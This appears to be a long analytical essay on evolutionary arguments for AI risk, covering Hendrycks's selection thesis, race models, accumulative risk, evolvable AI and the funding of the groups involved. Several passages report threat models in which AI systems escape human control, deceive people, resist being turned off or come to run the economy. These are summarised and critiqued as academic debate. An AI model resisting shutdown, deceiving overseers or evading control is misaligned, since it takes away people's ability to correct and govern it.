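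They also noted how far the process differs from animal evolution. Most animals inherit their genes from two parents in a single event, whereas one software update can pass an improvement in one driverless car to millions of others. Software patents can stop a trait from spreading. Algorithms also have designers with an objective, and Boudry and Friederich later based their reply to Hendrycks on this last point.

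The article was a proposal and contained no new data. Rahwan's centre at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin later collected data, including on how people learn from machines.

### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that people acquire from others and that can affect what they do. Culture meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. The paper argues that AI is simultaneously changing how ideas vary, how they pass between people and which ones people adopt.

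Their best evidence on variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a match where it made a move that, by its estimate, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Judged by a superhuman program, professional players had hardly improved since 1950, but their play got much better soon after the match. They copied some of AlphaGo's moves and began to invent others that were unlike both the program's moves and their own earlier ones.

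There is less evidence on transmission. Chatbots could preserve knowledge that people would otherwise lose, and researchers have used them to help revive dying languages. But language models perform poorly in languages with little training data, so using the models to correct texts in those languages may gradually erode the languages.

Selection works at three levels. Machines select what people see, people select machines, and people and machines compete to produce the same things, such as poems. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that appealing apps will multiply whether or not they are good for their users, and that training AI on human approval could help spread "highly believable myths". These suggestions are close to the Prague group's argument about culture, but Brinkmann and colleagues call them tentative. They also list possible benefits, and don't estimate how large the risks or benefits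 might be.

An idea can also become common without selection. In *Culture without copying or selection* (2021), Acerbi (who also co-wrote *Machine culture*), Charbonneau and colleagues used a computer model to show that traditions can persist because people tend to change an idea in the same direction when they reconstruct it. Chatbots could have the same effect. If millions of people ask one model to polish their emails, their prose will become more alike even if no style outcompetes another. Anyone who claims that selection has changed a culture therefore needs to rule out this explanation, as Pilgrim and colleagues did with their control market.

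### Five generations of players

Experiments can test whether people keep what they learn from a machine after it is gone. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, participants in a 2022 study imitated an AI's unintuitive but better solutions, though later learners didn't adopt them.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, found a more lasting effect. They paid 1,155 people to make ten moves through a network in which each move won or lost points, from −50 to +400. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the moves worth 400 points. People tend to avoid losses, and only one of the 600 participants in all-human populations discovered the strategy. A program discovered it in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks,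 while people had time to practise on only six.

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 mixed populations, three of the first-generation players were programs. Everyone in later generations was human and could choose a player from the previous generation to imitate after seeing the candidates' scores. The strategy survived to the last generation in nine of the mixed populations, four generations after the programs. Between 30% and 50% of the later players in mixed populations could explain the strategy in words, so many of them understood it and weren't just copying moves.

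This is good evidence that people can keep using a machine's discovery after the machine is gone, at least when conditions are favourable. The strategy was hard for people to find but easy to learn, it helped everyone who used it, and the scores accurately reflected its value. About 87% of participants chose to imitate the highest scorer. The experiment didn't test the harmful case, in which a strategy scores well at first but harms its users later, as an addictive app might.

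Agnieszka Czaplicka and two co-authors modelled machine influence and reached a similarly mixed view. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2024), they found that neither learning only from other people nor relying only on algorithms is the best way for a population to accumulate knowledge.

Other scholars doubt that AI should count as a participant in culture. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses a proposal by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans to treat large models as a social technology, closer to a market, a bureaucracy or the printing press than to an intelligent agent. If they are right, selection still acts on how people use the technology, but worrying about selfish AI agents makes little sense. The comparison fits a chatbot that summarises documents better than an agent that bids for contracts.

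### Racing for a prize

Developers also imitate each other, and they can copy each other's carelessness. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled this with evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread in a population when the more successful ones are copied. Cowen later found this kind of formal model missing from Hendrycks's paper, although this one describes the conduct of developers rather than the character of their AI systems.

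In a simplified version of the model, two teams race to develop a dominant AI system, which takes *W* rounds of work. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and they split it if they tie. A team that skips safety precautions works *s* times as fast and finishes in *W*/*s* rounds, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything. The full model also includes a smaller income in each round, the cost of precautions, and a chance that someone exposes a team that skips them. These hardly matter if the prize is large and the race is short.

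Han and colleagues compare what teams earn per round on average. Two safe teams each get half the prize over *W* rounds, or *B*/2*W* per round. If this amount counts as 1, an unsafe team that beats a safe one earns 2*s*, because it gets twice as much money and gets it *s* times as fast. It keeps this only if it avoids disaster, which has probability 1 − *p*. The payoffs are therefore:

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
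|---|---|---|
| Safe team earns | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe team earns | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

If all teams are safe, each earns 1. If all are unsafe, each earns *s*(1 − *p*). Safety is therefore better for the teams as a group when 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to:

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Whether safety spreads is a different matter. Teams in the model tend to copy those that earn more, and occasionally try something else. Safety prevails in the long run if one safe team is more likely to convert an unsafe population than one unsafe team is to convert a safe population. When the population is large, this depends on which strategy earns more if half of its opponents are safe and half are unsafe. A safe team then earns the average of 1 and 0, and an unsafe team earns the average of 2*s*(1 − *p*) and *s*(1 − *p*). Safety spreads when 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), or:

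*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Both conditions match those in the original. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, safety is collectively better once the risk of disaster exceeds 0.33, but it spreads only once the risk exceeds 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone. At a risk of 0.6, for example, a team facing a safe opponent earns 1.2 if it is unsafe and 1 if it is safe. Against an unsafe opponent, it earns 0.6 if it is unsafe and nothing if it is safe. Each team therefore earns more by being unsafe, whatever its opponent does, although both would earn more if both were safe.

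In simulations with 100 teams, unsafe development took over at a risk of 0.6 and safe development at 0.9, as predicted. Having more teams in each race makes the problem worse, because one unsafe team can beat all the safe ones. With five teams per race, the upper threshold rises to 0.94.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the dilemma zone. When the risk is higher, teams choose safety anyway. When it is lower, in what they call the innovation zone, the speed is worth the risk and enforcing safety would only reduce earnings.

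### What drives the result

The size of the dilemma zone depends heavily on who gets the prize when an unsafe team fails. In the model nobody gets it, so a safe team that has lost the race earns nothing even if the winner then suffers a disaster. If the surviving team instead collected the whole prize, and two unsafe teams failed independently of each other, the thresholds for *s* = 1.5 would be about 0.58 and 0.59, and the dilemma would almost disappear. This version may suit ordinary commercial failures, where competitors take over the failed company's customers, while the original suits a disaster that discredits or destroys the whole industry.

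The innovation zone in short races exists only because the model measures earnings per round, which rewards finishing sooner. If teams cared only about their total winnings from one race, speed would help them come first but have no value in itself. Safety would then be collectively better at any risk above zero, though it would spread only when the risk exceeded 0.67. Rewarding speed is reasonable if teams can move on to another prize, or if society benefits from having the technology earlier.

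The most serious omission is harm to people outside the race, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the teams' average earnings. In one extension, a disaster also costs a safe opponent some or all of its earnings, but the public's losses still don't count. Including them would lower the risk at which safety becomes collectively better, but not the risk at which safety spreads, since teams copy whoever earns more. The dilemma zone would therefore grow. This makes the advice against regulating the innovation zone much weaker for AI that could harm bystanders.

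Han and colleagues recommend that governments sometimes encourage risk-taking in races with a distant prize, where income in each round matters more than the prize. Suppose teams share a market worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and nobody checks for unsafe work. Two safe teams earn 1 each and two unsafe teams earn 2(1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the risk from unsafe work, so safety is collectively better only when the risk exceeds 0.5. But the strategy of starting safe and then copying the opponent's last move can spread once the risk exceeds 0.25, which would leave developers too cautious when the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5.

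This recommendation seems less well supported than the analysis of short races. In the payoff table, a team that copies an unsafe opponent runs no risk of disaster, although Han and colleagues state that risk grows with the number of unsafe rounds. If such a team ran the same risk as its opponent, both thresholds in this example would be 0.5 and developers would not be too cautious. This change would not affect the analysis of short races, because an unsafe team wins the prize there before retaliation can hurt it.

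The model supports Hendrycks's second step, that competition can spread behavior that leaves the competitors worse off, and it shows when to expect this. It gives no evidence about how large *p* or *s* is for any real AI project.

### Harms that add up

In the race model, disaster is a single event, as it is in most writing on existential risk from AI. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an existential catastrophe comes from one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. Under the alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from AI gradually make society less resilient until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

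Kasirzadeh compares this to an electrical grid, in which the failure of one power station can overload others. Suppose three stations can each produce 100 units and each produces 60. If one fails, the other two can make up the loss by producing 90 each. If demand rises until each station produces 70, customers will notice no difference, but the same failure would now require 105 from each remaining station, and the whole grid would go down.

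To show how AI could have this effect, Kasirzadeh describes a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made reasonable public debate almost impossible, hacked household devices attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. These problems worsen each other through the economy, politics and the military. For example, surveillance provokes resistance, which governments meet with more surveillance.

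If this is right, people who study misinformation or job losses are also working on existential risk, and it is a mistake to treat these as separate fields, as people commonly do. That conclusion holds even if one doubts the scenario, because a society with reliable information and a secure grid would also cope better with a decisive event.

But the scenario is a thought experiment and doesn't show that collapse is likely. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other research to locate the critical thresholds, and until they are known, nobody can distinguish a society near collapse from one in temporary trouble. She also assumes that fragility grows overall, despite partial recoveries. Jedlička's objection about corrective feedback suggests that this assumption needs the most defense.

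Accumulative risk resembles gradual disempowerment, but its warning signs would be different. The Prague group describes an economy and a state that can go on working well without people's participation, so a government worried about gradual disempowerment should watch people's share of income and influence. In Kasirzadeh's account, the economy and the state become fragile and break, and the signs to watch for are blackouts, financial panics and falling trust. Her argument also doesn't depend on selection, since harms can pile up even if nothing favours the systems that cause them.

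### Merging with AI, or losing to it

Evolutionary biologists have also raised the possibility that AI could change what counts as an individual. Some of the largest steps in the history of life did this, as when genes joined into chromosomes, single cells joined into bodies, and some insects formed colonies whose members work as parts of a whole. Biologists call these steps major evolutionary transitions, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described in a 1995 book.

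Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether people and AI might become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the two as a unit. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they draw on the origin of complex cells, in which two independent microbes merged. One became the mitochondria that power our cells and can no longer live alone, so a merger can leave one partner with very little independence.

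They present the idea as speculative. In a 2026 article, Rainey set out conditions for recognising such a transition. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology summarises these conditions in *When does a tool become part of an individual?* Combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection could act on the combination as a whole.

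People and their assistants don't seem to meet these conditions today. Children don't inherit their parents' chatbot the way daughter cells inherit mitochondria, people can change assistants in an afternoon, and one model serves millions of users. Companies are a better candidate, because a firm that combines staff and AI in a certain way can open new branches on the same pattern, and rivals can imitate it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Machine Culture* suggests that competition between such human–machine groups is likely to shape future progress. But a firm's success would not guarantee its employees anything, which is the problem Kulveit raised with his theory of firms and their staff.

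In *Evolvable AI*, Szathmáry, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels argued that AI systems may soon meet all the criteria for Darwinian evolution. Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which these systems replace or dominate humans rather than merge with them. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three expect human control to fail because any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for traits that help escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This doesn't require intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates animals far more complex than itself.

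They also answer the comparison with dogs. Breeders have mostly selected animals for traits, such as a thick coat, that don't affect whether people can control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may also make a system better at deceiving people and escaping. This is the strongest reply to Boudry and Friederich so far, because it doesn't require anyone to select for selfishness. Similarly, in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, a market that charged for long answers ended up selecting for wrong ones.

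The strength of that link among AI systems is an empirical question, and developers can also select for obedience, as dog breeders did. The antibiotic comparison holds only if some variants can already resist control and keep multiplying while the others die. It fits programs that copy themselves across the internet much better than models that a company trains and releases one at a time.

Boudry argued in his letter that the danger is still distant. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry responded that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. He added that evolution offers some reassuring precedents, since parasites almost never wipe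 out their host populations.

The objection about costs is a reasonable argument against a general ban on AI, but a much less convincing one against withholding self-replicating agents, a measure Boudry supports anyway. The precedent of parasites is weaker, because a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, whereas an AI that could run its own power stations and factories would not need people to survive.

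In a third letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeding and open ecosystems useful but think that regulators can't apply it without measurements. They propose adding an assessment of "evolvability" to existing risk management, to determine when a deployed system can evolve enough to warrant special controls. This would at least replace a general argument about whether AI is domesticated with questions about particular systems, such as whether an agent can make working copies of itself and whether those copies inherit its changes.

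### Who was there first

Kasirzadeh traces the idea that machines might come to dominate humanity to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In the modern debate, several academics also preceded the safety groups. Han, Pereira and Santos had been modelling the evolution of cooperation since at least 2011. Their race model and Rahwan's programme both date from 2019, four years before Hendrycks's paper. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk appeared in January 2024, a year before *Gradual Disempowerment*.

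It is less clear who came first on evolving AI. Rainey published a first article on humans and AI as a new individual in 2023, the same year as Hendrycks's paper. Szathmáry had worked on major transitions for decades, but *Evolvable AI* came three years after Hendrycks's paper and partly responds to the debate Hendrycks started. Academics already had most of the ideas, including imitation, competition and selection by markets, and Hendrycks combined them into a prediction about selfish and powerful AI agents. The academic models and experiments support that prediction less than they support the other ideas.

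Han, Kasirzadeh and Rahwan brought some of their research into AI safety when they later helped write the Cooperative AI Foundation's report.

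## Who paid for the work

Governments paid for much of the academic research. The Max Planck Society, which employs Rahwan and Rainey, gets most of its money from German public funds, and Hammond and colleagues list UK research councils among the funders of contributors to their report. The Center for AI Safety, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Prague group relied mostly on a few private donors. If those donors had already decided which conclusions they wanted, the spread of the arguments would be weaker evidence that the arguments are good. The grants give some reason to worry about this for multi-agent research, but very little for the selection argument, which hardly anyone funded directly.

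### The Center for AI Safety loses two donors

The Center's first large donor seems to have been FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Its new managers later tried to trace its payments. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) describes a court motion in which they said FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the Center in 2022. According to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*, the payments ran from May to September, and the managers complained that the Center had refused a request from them.

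The Center's tax filings are consistent with that figure. Cause IQ, which compiles such filings, lists the Center's total 2022 revenue as $6.66 million. That could include either the FTX money or the $5.16 million that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy awarded that November, but not both in full. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists the Open Philanthropy money under 2023, so most of the 2022 revenue probably came from FTX. This isn't certain, because a charity and its donor may record the same grant in different years.

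Open Philanthropy recommends grants to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) describes the $5.16 million as general support, which a charity can spend on anything within its mission. In February 2023, Open Philanthropy added $1.43 million, mainly for a fellowship for philosophers, with some for a workshop and competition prizes. In April, it gave another $4.03 million in general support. In October, it made an "exit grant" of $1.87 million to cover about a year of operations, without giving a public reason for ending its support.

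These grants total about $12.5 million, but that figure doesn't measure spending on the selection argument. Nearly 90% was general support for research, field-building and advocacy on catastrophic risks from AI. Hendrycks's paper on natural selection was an essay by one person with no experiments, so it can't have cost more than a small fraction of the total. The paper doesn't seem to explain the exit either, since it appeared in March 2023 and Open Philanthropy gave the Center another $4 million a month later.

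Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, then became a major donor. He pays for most of the grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which lists $1.35 million for the Center and its sister political advocacy organisation in 2023 and $5.09 million in 2024. Just over half of the 2024 money was for the advocacy organisation, whose total revenue in 2023 was about $719,000, according to Cause IQ. Another $300,000 was for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls exports of advanced chips. OpenAI's non-profit also gave the Center $333,333 in 2024.

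The Center survived losing FTX and Open Philanthropy within a year of each other partly because another rich individual stepped in. That support also declined, with the fund's recommendations for the two organisations falling to $1.06 million in 2025 and $135,000 in 2026. The 2026 recommendations also included a pledge of up to $357,000 that depended on the Center raising money elsewhere.

### One donor for the Cooperative AI Foundation

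The Cooperative AI Foundation depended even more heavily on one source. In May 2021 it announced a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit. On the foundation's launch page, the donor described its aim as improving the quality of life of future generations. The donor renamed itself Polaris Ventures in 2022, when it had assets of around $200 million, according to *Polaris Ventures* (2023), an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

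Macroscopic has an unusually direct interest in multi-agent risk. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026) lists conflict first among the existential risks Macroscopic wants to reduce, and cooperative AI as one way to reduce it. Its other concerns include the misuse of AI by fanatics and the welfare of AI systems. Obedient AI systems can still come into conflict, so a donor worried about conflict has good reason to look beyond the safety of single systems.

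The Cooperative AI Foundation's choice of research reflects the same worry. It favors work that helps agents cooperate over work that could equally help them deceive or threaten each other. Dafoe and colleagues had proposed cooperative AI as a field in 2020, before Macroscopic's commitment, and Dafoe went on to chair the Foundation's board.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) lists that year's instalment from Polaris as £1,948,409, which was all of the Foundation's grant income and 99% of its total income. The Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) lists the next instalment as $3.0 million. At that year's exchange rates, this was again roughly all of its grant income, which was £2.36 million. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE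 AI FOUNDATION* shows no income from government grants in 2022, 2023 or 2024.

At the end of 2024, the Foundation had reserves of £2.72 million, enough for about 19 months at that year's rate of spending. If Macroscopic had left then, the Foundation would have been in a better position than the Center for AI Safety was in 2023, when the exit grant gave the Center about 12 months.

These reserves also suggest that money was not the main limit on the field's growth. The Foundation had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024 if it found enough good proposals. It received more than 350 applications and funded three, worth £657,000 in total. Of 150 applications for its new PhD fellowships, it judged only 30% both relevant and high quality. A funder with broader criteria might have found more to support, and the Foundation responded by describing more precisely what it wanted.

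Most of this spending was for multi-agent work, unlike Open Philanthropy's general support for the Center for AI Safety. As of December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) listed 12 research grants worth about $3.1 million. Among the largest was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems. Polaris had separately promised the laboratory $3 million. A project at the University of Bonn received €172,000 to use methods from complex systems research to find out when agents learn to cooperate without their designers intending it. Another, at the University of Washington, received $293,574 to study how norms emerge among self-interested agents, partly by developing simulations of shared resources.

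None of the 12 descriptions mentions selection among AI systems. The Washington project is fairly closely related, because norms can spread when agents copy successful neighbours, but its stated subject is cooperation.

### The Prague group's money came later

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported the Alignment of Complex Systems group since 2022, the year the group announced its founding. The fund recommended $425,000 that year, $58,000 in 2023 and $64,000 in 2024, all as general support from Tallinn. The group has also had other donors.

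The group and its co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. In its next two rounds, the fund recommended $1.75 million for the group, more than three times the total for the previous three years, and promised up to $534,000 more if the group raised money from others. This suggests that the funding was more a result of the paper than its cause. The paper may not be the only reason for the increase, because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a source of the fund's grants in 2026 and contributed $622,000 of the group's total.

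Tallinn's interest in the subject predates these figures. In 2021, a year after Critch and Krueger published their agenda on many people delegating to many AI systems, the fund recommended $898,000 for Critch's work at Berkeley and $1 million for Krueger's group at Cambridge. Both grants were general support, and neither researcher worked only on multi-agent risks. Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

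### Shared donors and double roles

Every major private donor named so far was also an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn led its $124 million first funding round, and Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part, according to the EA Forum. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, led the $580 million second round, in which Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the Cooperative AI Foundation's five founding trustees and left its board in March 2025.

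There is little sign that donors' stakes in an AI company kept them from funding research that blames competition among AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues used Anthropic as an example of a company that gave way to commercial pressure, a few months after the Center had received its first grant from Moskovitz's foundation. In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz also gave about $1.5 million between them to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Donors mainly trying to protect an investment would be unlikely to fund such a campaign.

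A more serious problem is that a few people's judgement counts several times. Tallinn and Moskovitz have both supported the Center for AI Safety and the Prague group, so funding for both groups doesn't mean two independent sets of donors examined their ideas and were convinced.

Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the report by Hammond and colleagues, is also a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation and a grantmaker at Macroscopic. The Charity Commission's *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* dates the appointment as trustee to 6 June 2025, four months after the Foundation published the report. The trustees set the Foundation's strategy and decide on its larger grants, so an employee of its main donor has a say in how it spends the donor's money. Donors often have people on the boards of charities they support, and the Foundation lists both of Clifton's roles on its website.

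Several of the Foundation's grantees co-wrote the report, including Wolfram Barfuss, who leads the Bonn project, and Jakob Foerster, whose Oxford laboratory received £166,370. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field whose main funder often supports the people best qualified to write about multi-agent risk. But it makes the report's long author list weaker evidence of independent agreement than it appears.

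### Compared with single-system safety

The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports both kinds of research, so its grants allow a rough comparison. The Alignment Research Center and METR, which began as a team there, mostly study individual models. METR does this by testing what models can do. Redwood Research works on keeping a model under control even if it can't be trusted. The table shows the fund's recommendations, with conditional matching pledges in brackets. The second column includes the Center for AI Safety's advocacy organisation.

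| Year | Prague group | Center for AI Safety | Alignment Research Center and METR | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $425,000 | none | $2,179,000 | $1,274,000 |
| 2023 | $58,000 | $1,351,000 | $3,247,000 | $1,098,000 |
| 2024 | $64,000 | $5,089,000 | $401,000 | none |
| 2025 | $400,000 (+ $306,000) | $1,061,000 | $120,000 (+ $428,000) | none |
| 2026 | $1,352,000 (+ $228,000) | $135,000 (+ $357,000) | $775,000 (+ $1,426,000) | none |

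In 2022 and 2023, the fund recommended about 16 times as much money for the organisations in the last two columns as for the Prague group. By 2026 the Prague group was receiving more than METR in outright grants, though METR would receive more in total if both earned their full matching pledges.

The change is striking, but it doesn't show that multi-agent work had caught up across the field. A small grant may mean that an organisation has found money elsewhere. The table also omits both the other single-system research that the fund supports and what AI companies spend on the safety of their own models. The Center for AI Safety's column can't be assigned to either side, because its general support paid for single-system research, advocacy and work on competition.

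The comparison is evidence against the idea that the arguments spread because rich donors gave them more money than the alternatives. While Hendrycks and the Prague group were developing their arguments, this fund gave far more to organisations that studied single AI systems.

### New money in 2026

The largest sum reserved for multi-agent safety came well after the arguments had gained attention. On 11 June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered researchers up to $10 million, more than three times the value of the research grants the foundation had listed by the end of 2024. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA is a British government agency that funds research. Google's charitable arm also supports the call. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 per project, or up to $1 million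 in a higher tier, and the partners expected to announce the awards in the autumn.

This gave the Foundation's field public money and ended its reliance on Macroscopic, at least for one programme. It also brought in an AI company, Google DeepMind, as a sponsor. The company has a practical reason to pay, since its agents will have to deal with agents built by other companies. It might therefore favour research that helps such agents work together safely over research into whether companies should release so many of them. The announcement doesn't break down the $10 million by partner, so it is hard to judge how much influence each will have.

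The call covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of large networks of agents, systems for establishing agents' identity and reputation, and ways of monitoring agents after release. Its rationale is that market forces will solve some multi-agent problems and research must fill the gaps. The selection argument gives less reason to rely on markets, because it holds that competition is a cause of the harm. Selection is not one of the four priorities, but a researcher who wanted to repeat Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment on a larger scale could probably apply under test environments, which include virtual marketplaces.

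## Which audiences were addressed, and in what words

Research groups mostly had to convince magazine readers, philosophers, students, machine learning researchers and officials rather than donors, and they changed their wording to suit the audience. In 2023, *TIME* published the argument that natural selection could help AI supplant humans as the dominant species. Two years later, the report by Hammond and colleagues, whose readers included officials, listed selection pressures third among seven risk factors.

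### An assistant gets promoted

The press took up the selection argument before Hendrycks wrote about it for the public. In April 2023, the Genetic Literacy Project's *In Darwinian twist, AI could go Terminator and gain upper hand* quoted the two premises of his paper, that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development" and that it "tends to give rise to selfish behavior". Hendrycks had hedged both premises, but the headline referred to the killer robot of the *Terminator* films.

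On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence did not explain how AI might cause extinction, so people could sign it without agreeing on a mechanism.

The next day, Hendrycks (2023) gave *TIME*'s readers an argument for concern in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*. *TIME* illustrated the essay with its cover on "The End of Humanity". The essay opens with the statement, which it credits to a "broad coalition of AI experts", and acknowledges that people still debate the exact nature of the risks. Signing the statement did not commit anyone to the Darwinian argument, but readers who saw the two together might well have thought it did.

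Hendrycks tells a story about a chief executive who asks an AI assistant to draft some emails and suggest purchases. The assistant does this better than the staff, so it gets control of the whole inbox and then of the bank accounts. After the assistant goes months without an error, the chief executive checks its work less and gives it broader goals, such as designing the next product or exploiting security flaws in a competitor's computers. Companies that restrict their AI fall behind. Eventually the chief executive is in charge in name only, and AI corporations run the economy.

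The story is hard to dismiss because a sensible manager might take almost any of these steps. But it contains surprisingly little natural selection among AIs. It has one assistant, which gets better at its job, deceives nobody and attacks a competitor only because its owner asks it to. Competition eliminates the companies that keep people in charge. A version of this argument about incentives was public in 2023, two years before the Prague group made much the same one.

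The essay's other main example, the "survival of the most addictive" among social media algorithms, does involve selection among AI systems. It suited a general audience because most readers use social media and can see that the companies need not intend any harm. Hendrycks writes that the process has "already caused massive harm to society" but gives no evidence of how much. The example supports only part of the conclusion, because an addictive algorithm harms users while serving its owner, and Hendrycks warns that owners will lose control too.

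Hendrycks's claim about self-preservation has a similar gap. He writes that "we will select against AIs that are easy to turn off", which could mean that we will keep AIs we depend on or that we will favor AIs that resist being turned off. A hospital may well keep software it could not manage without, such as its patient records system, but it has no obvious reason to prefer software that refuses to stop when told to. His examples are AIs built into power grids or the internet, which would be disruptive to switch off because people depend on them, but these examples do not show that the AIs would resist.

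In the essay, Hendrycks asks for early regulation and public funding of safety research, which readers could support without having an opinion about evolution. To make the case, he cites corporate investment in AI, which rose from $12.7 billion in 2015 to $93.5 billion in 2021. The essay leaves out most of what made the original paper unusual, including kin selection and the other mechanisms of cooperation, and the proposals for an AI Leviathan and for withholding rights from AIs.

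Nobody seems to have measured whether the essay changed its readers' minds, so any claim about its effect on public opinion is guesswork. That effect would also be hard to separate from that of the extinction statement.

### Philosophers, and a critique in Hendrycks's own issue

The Center for AI Safety approached philosophers differently, asking them to find problems in the field's ideas. Its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* describes the aim as clarifying concepts that AI safety researchers had left vague. One sample question is what processes might shape the behaviour of advanced AI systems. Natural selection is a possible answer, but the question doesn't presuppose it.

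The fellows wrote 18 papers, some on "multipolar scenarios", in which several powerful AIs exist and none dominates, but this seems to have been a minor theme. Of the 13 academic papers and drafts named on the fellowship's news page, only "The Polarity Problem", by Cameron Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, has a title that is clearly about such scenarios. Several of the others concern a single system, for instance whether it would let people shut it down. The Center for AI Safety's page on Kirk-Giannini lists cooperation and conflict between future AI systems among that fellow's subjects, along with AI wellbeing and interpretability.

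Fellows were free to reach reassuring conclusions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also published a paper titled "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe." The fellows also sought feedback from technical researchers by posting a collection of drafts, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, on the Alignment Forum.

The fellowship also produced a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited. The journal published some of the fellows' work, including an article by William D'Alessandro. He had drafted "Is Deontological AI Safe?" in May 2023, and his article *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024) took up the same question of whether moral rules would make AI safe. It was printed in 2025 in what appears to be the special issue. The contents list in Digitale Bibliotheek, a Dutch library catalogue,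 begins with David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis", so the issue also included sceptics.

The special issue also included Boudry and Friederich's critique of Hendrycks, according to Boudry's summary of the article and an EA Forum post by one of the issue's editors, apparently Kirk-Giannini. The post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, has the same title as Cowen's. The editor called the evolutionary argument influential and said the critique shows it has serious problems.

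Hendrycks co-edited the issue that contained the fullest attack on his own argument, and his co-editor seems to have sided with the critics. This suggests that the issue was open to disagreement, but it also limits what publication there can show about the argument's standing among philosophers. They considered the argument important enough to examine in detail, though they did not necessarily accept it.

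Boudry is the best-documented example of a reader reached by the evolutionary wording. Many writers on AI risk rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to survive and gain resources because doing so would help it achieve that goal. Boudry finds this idea speculative. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he calls Hendrycks's paper "seminal" and finds it strange that others neglect evolution, which has a record of producing selfish creatures. He had assumed that natural selection was the most plausible route to a selfish AI, so a paper claiming that it was already under way got his attention.

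Boudry then wrote an article arguing against the paper's conclusion. Hendrycks's choice of words had led someone unmoved by the standard argument to consider his case, but it also opened his use of evolutionary theory to criticism from a specialist in evolution.

### What students learn about selection

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety released *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook by Hendrycks for readers with no technical background. One of its eight chapters covers the safety of single agents. Another presents AI systems and the societies around them as complex systems, whose response to outside pressure is hard to predict. A chapter on collective action problems uses game theory and bargaining theory to explain how people, AIs and mixed groups can end up with outcomes that none of them wanted. It also covers the evolutionary forces acting on AI development.

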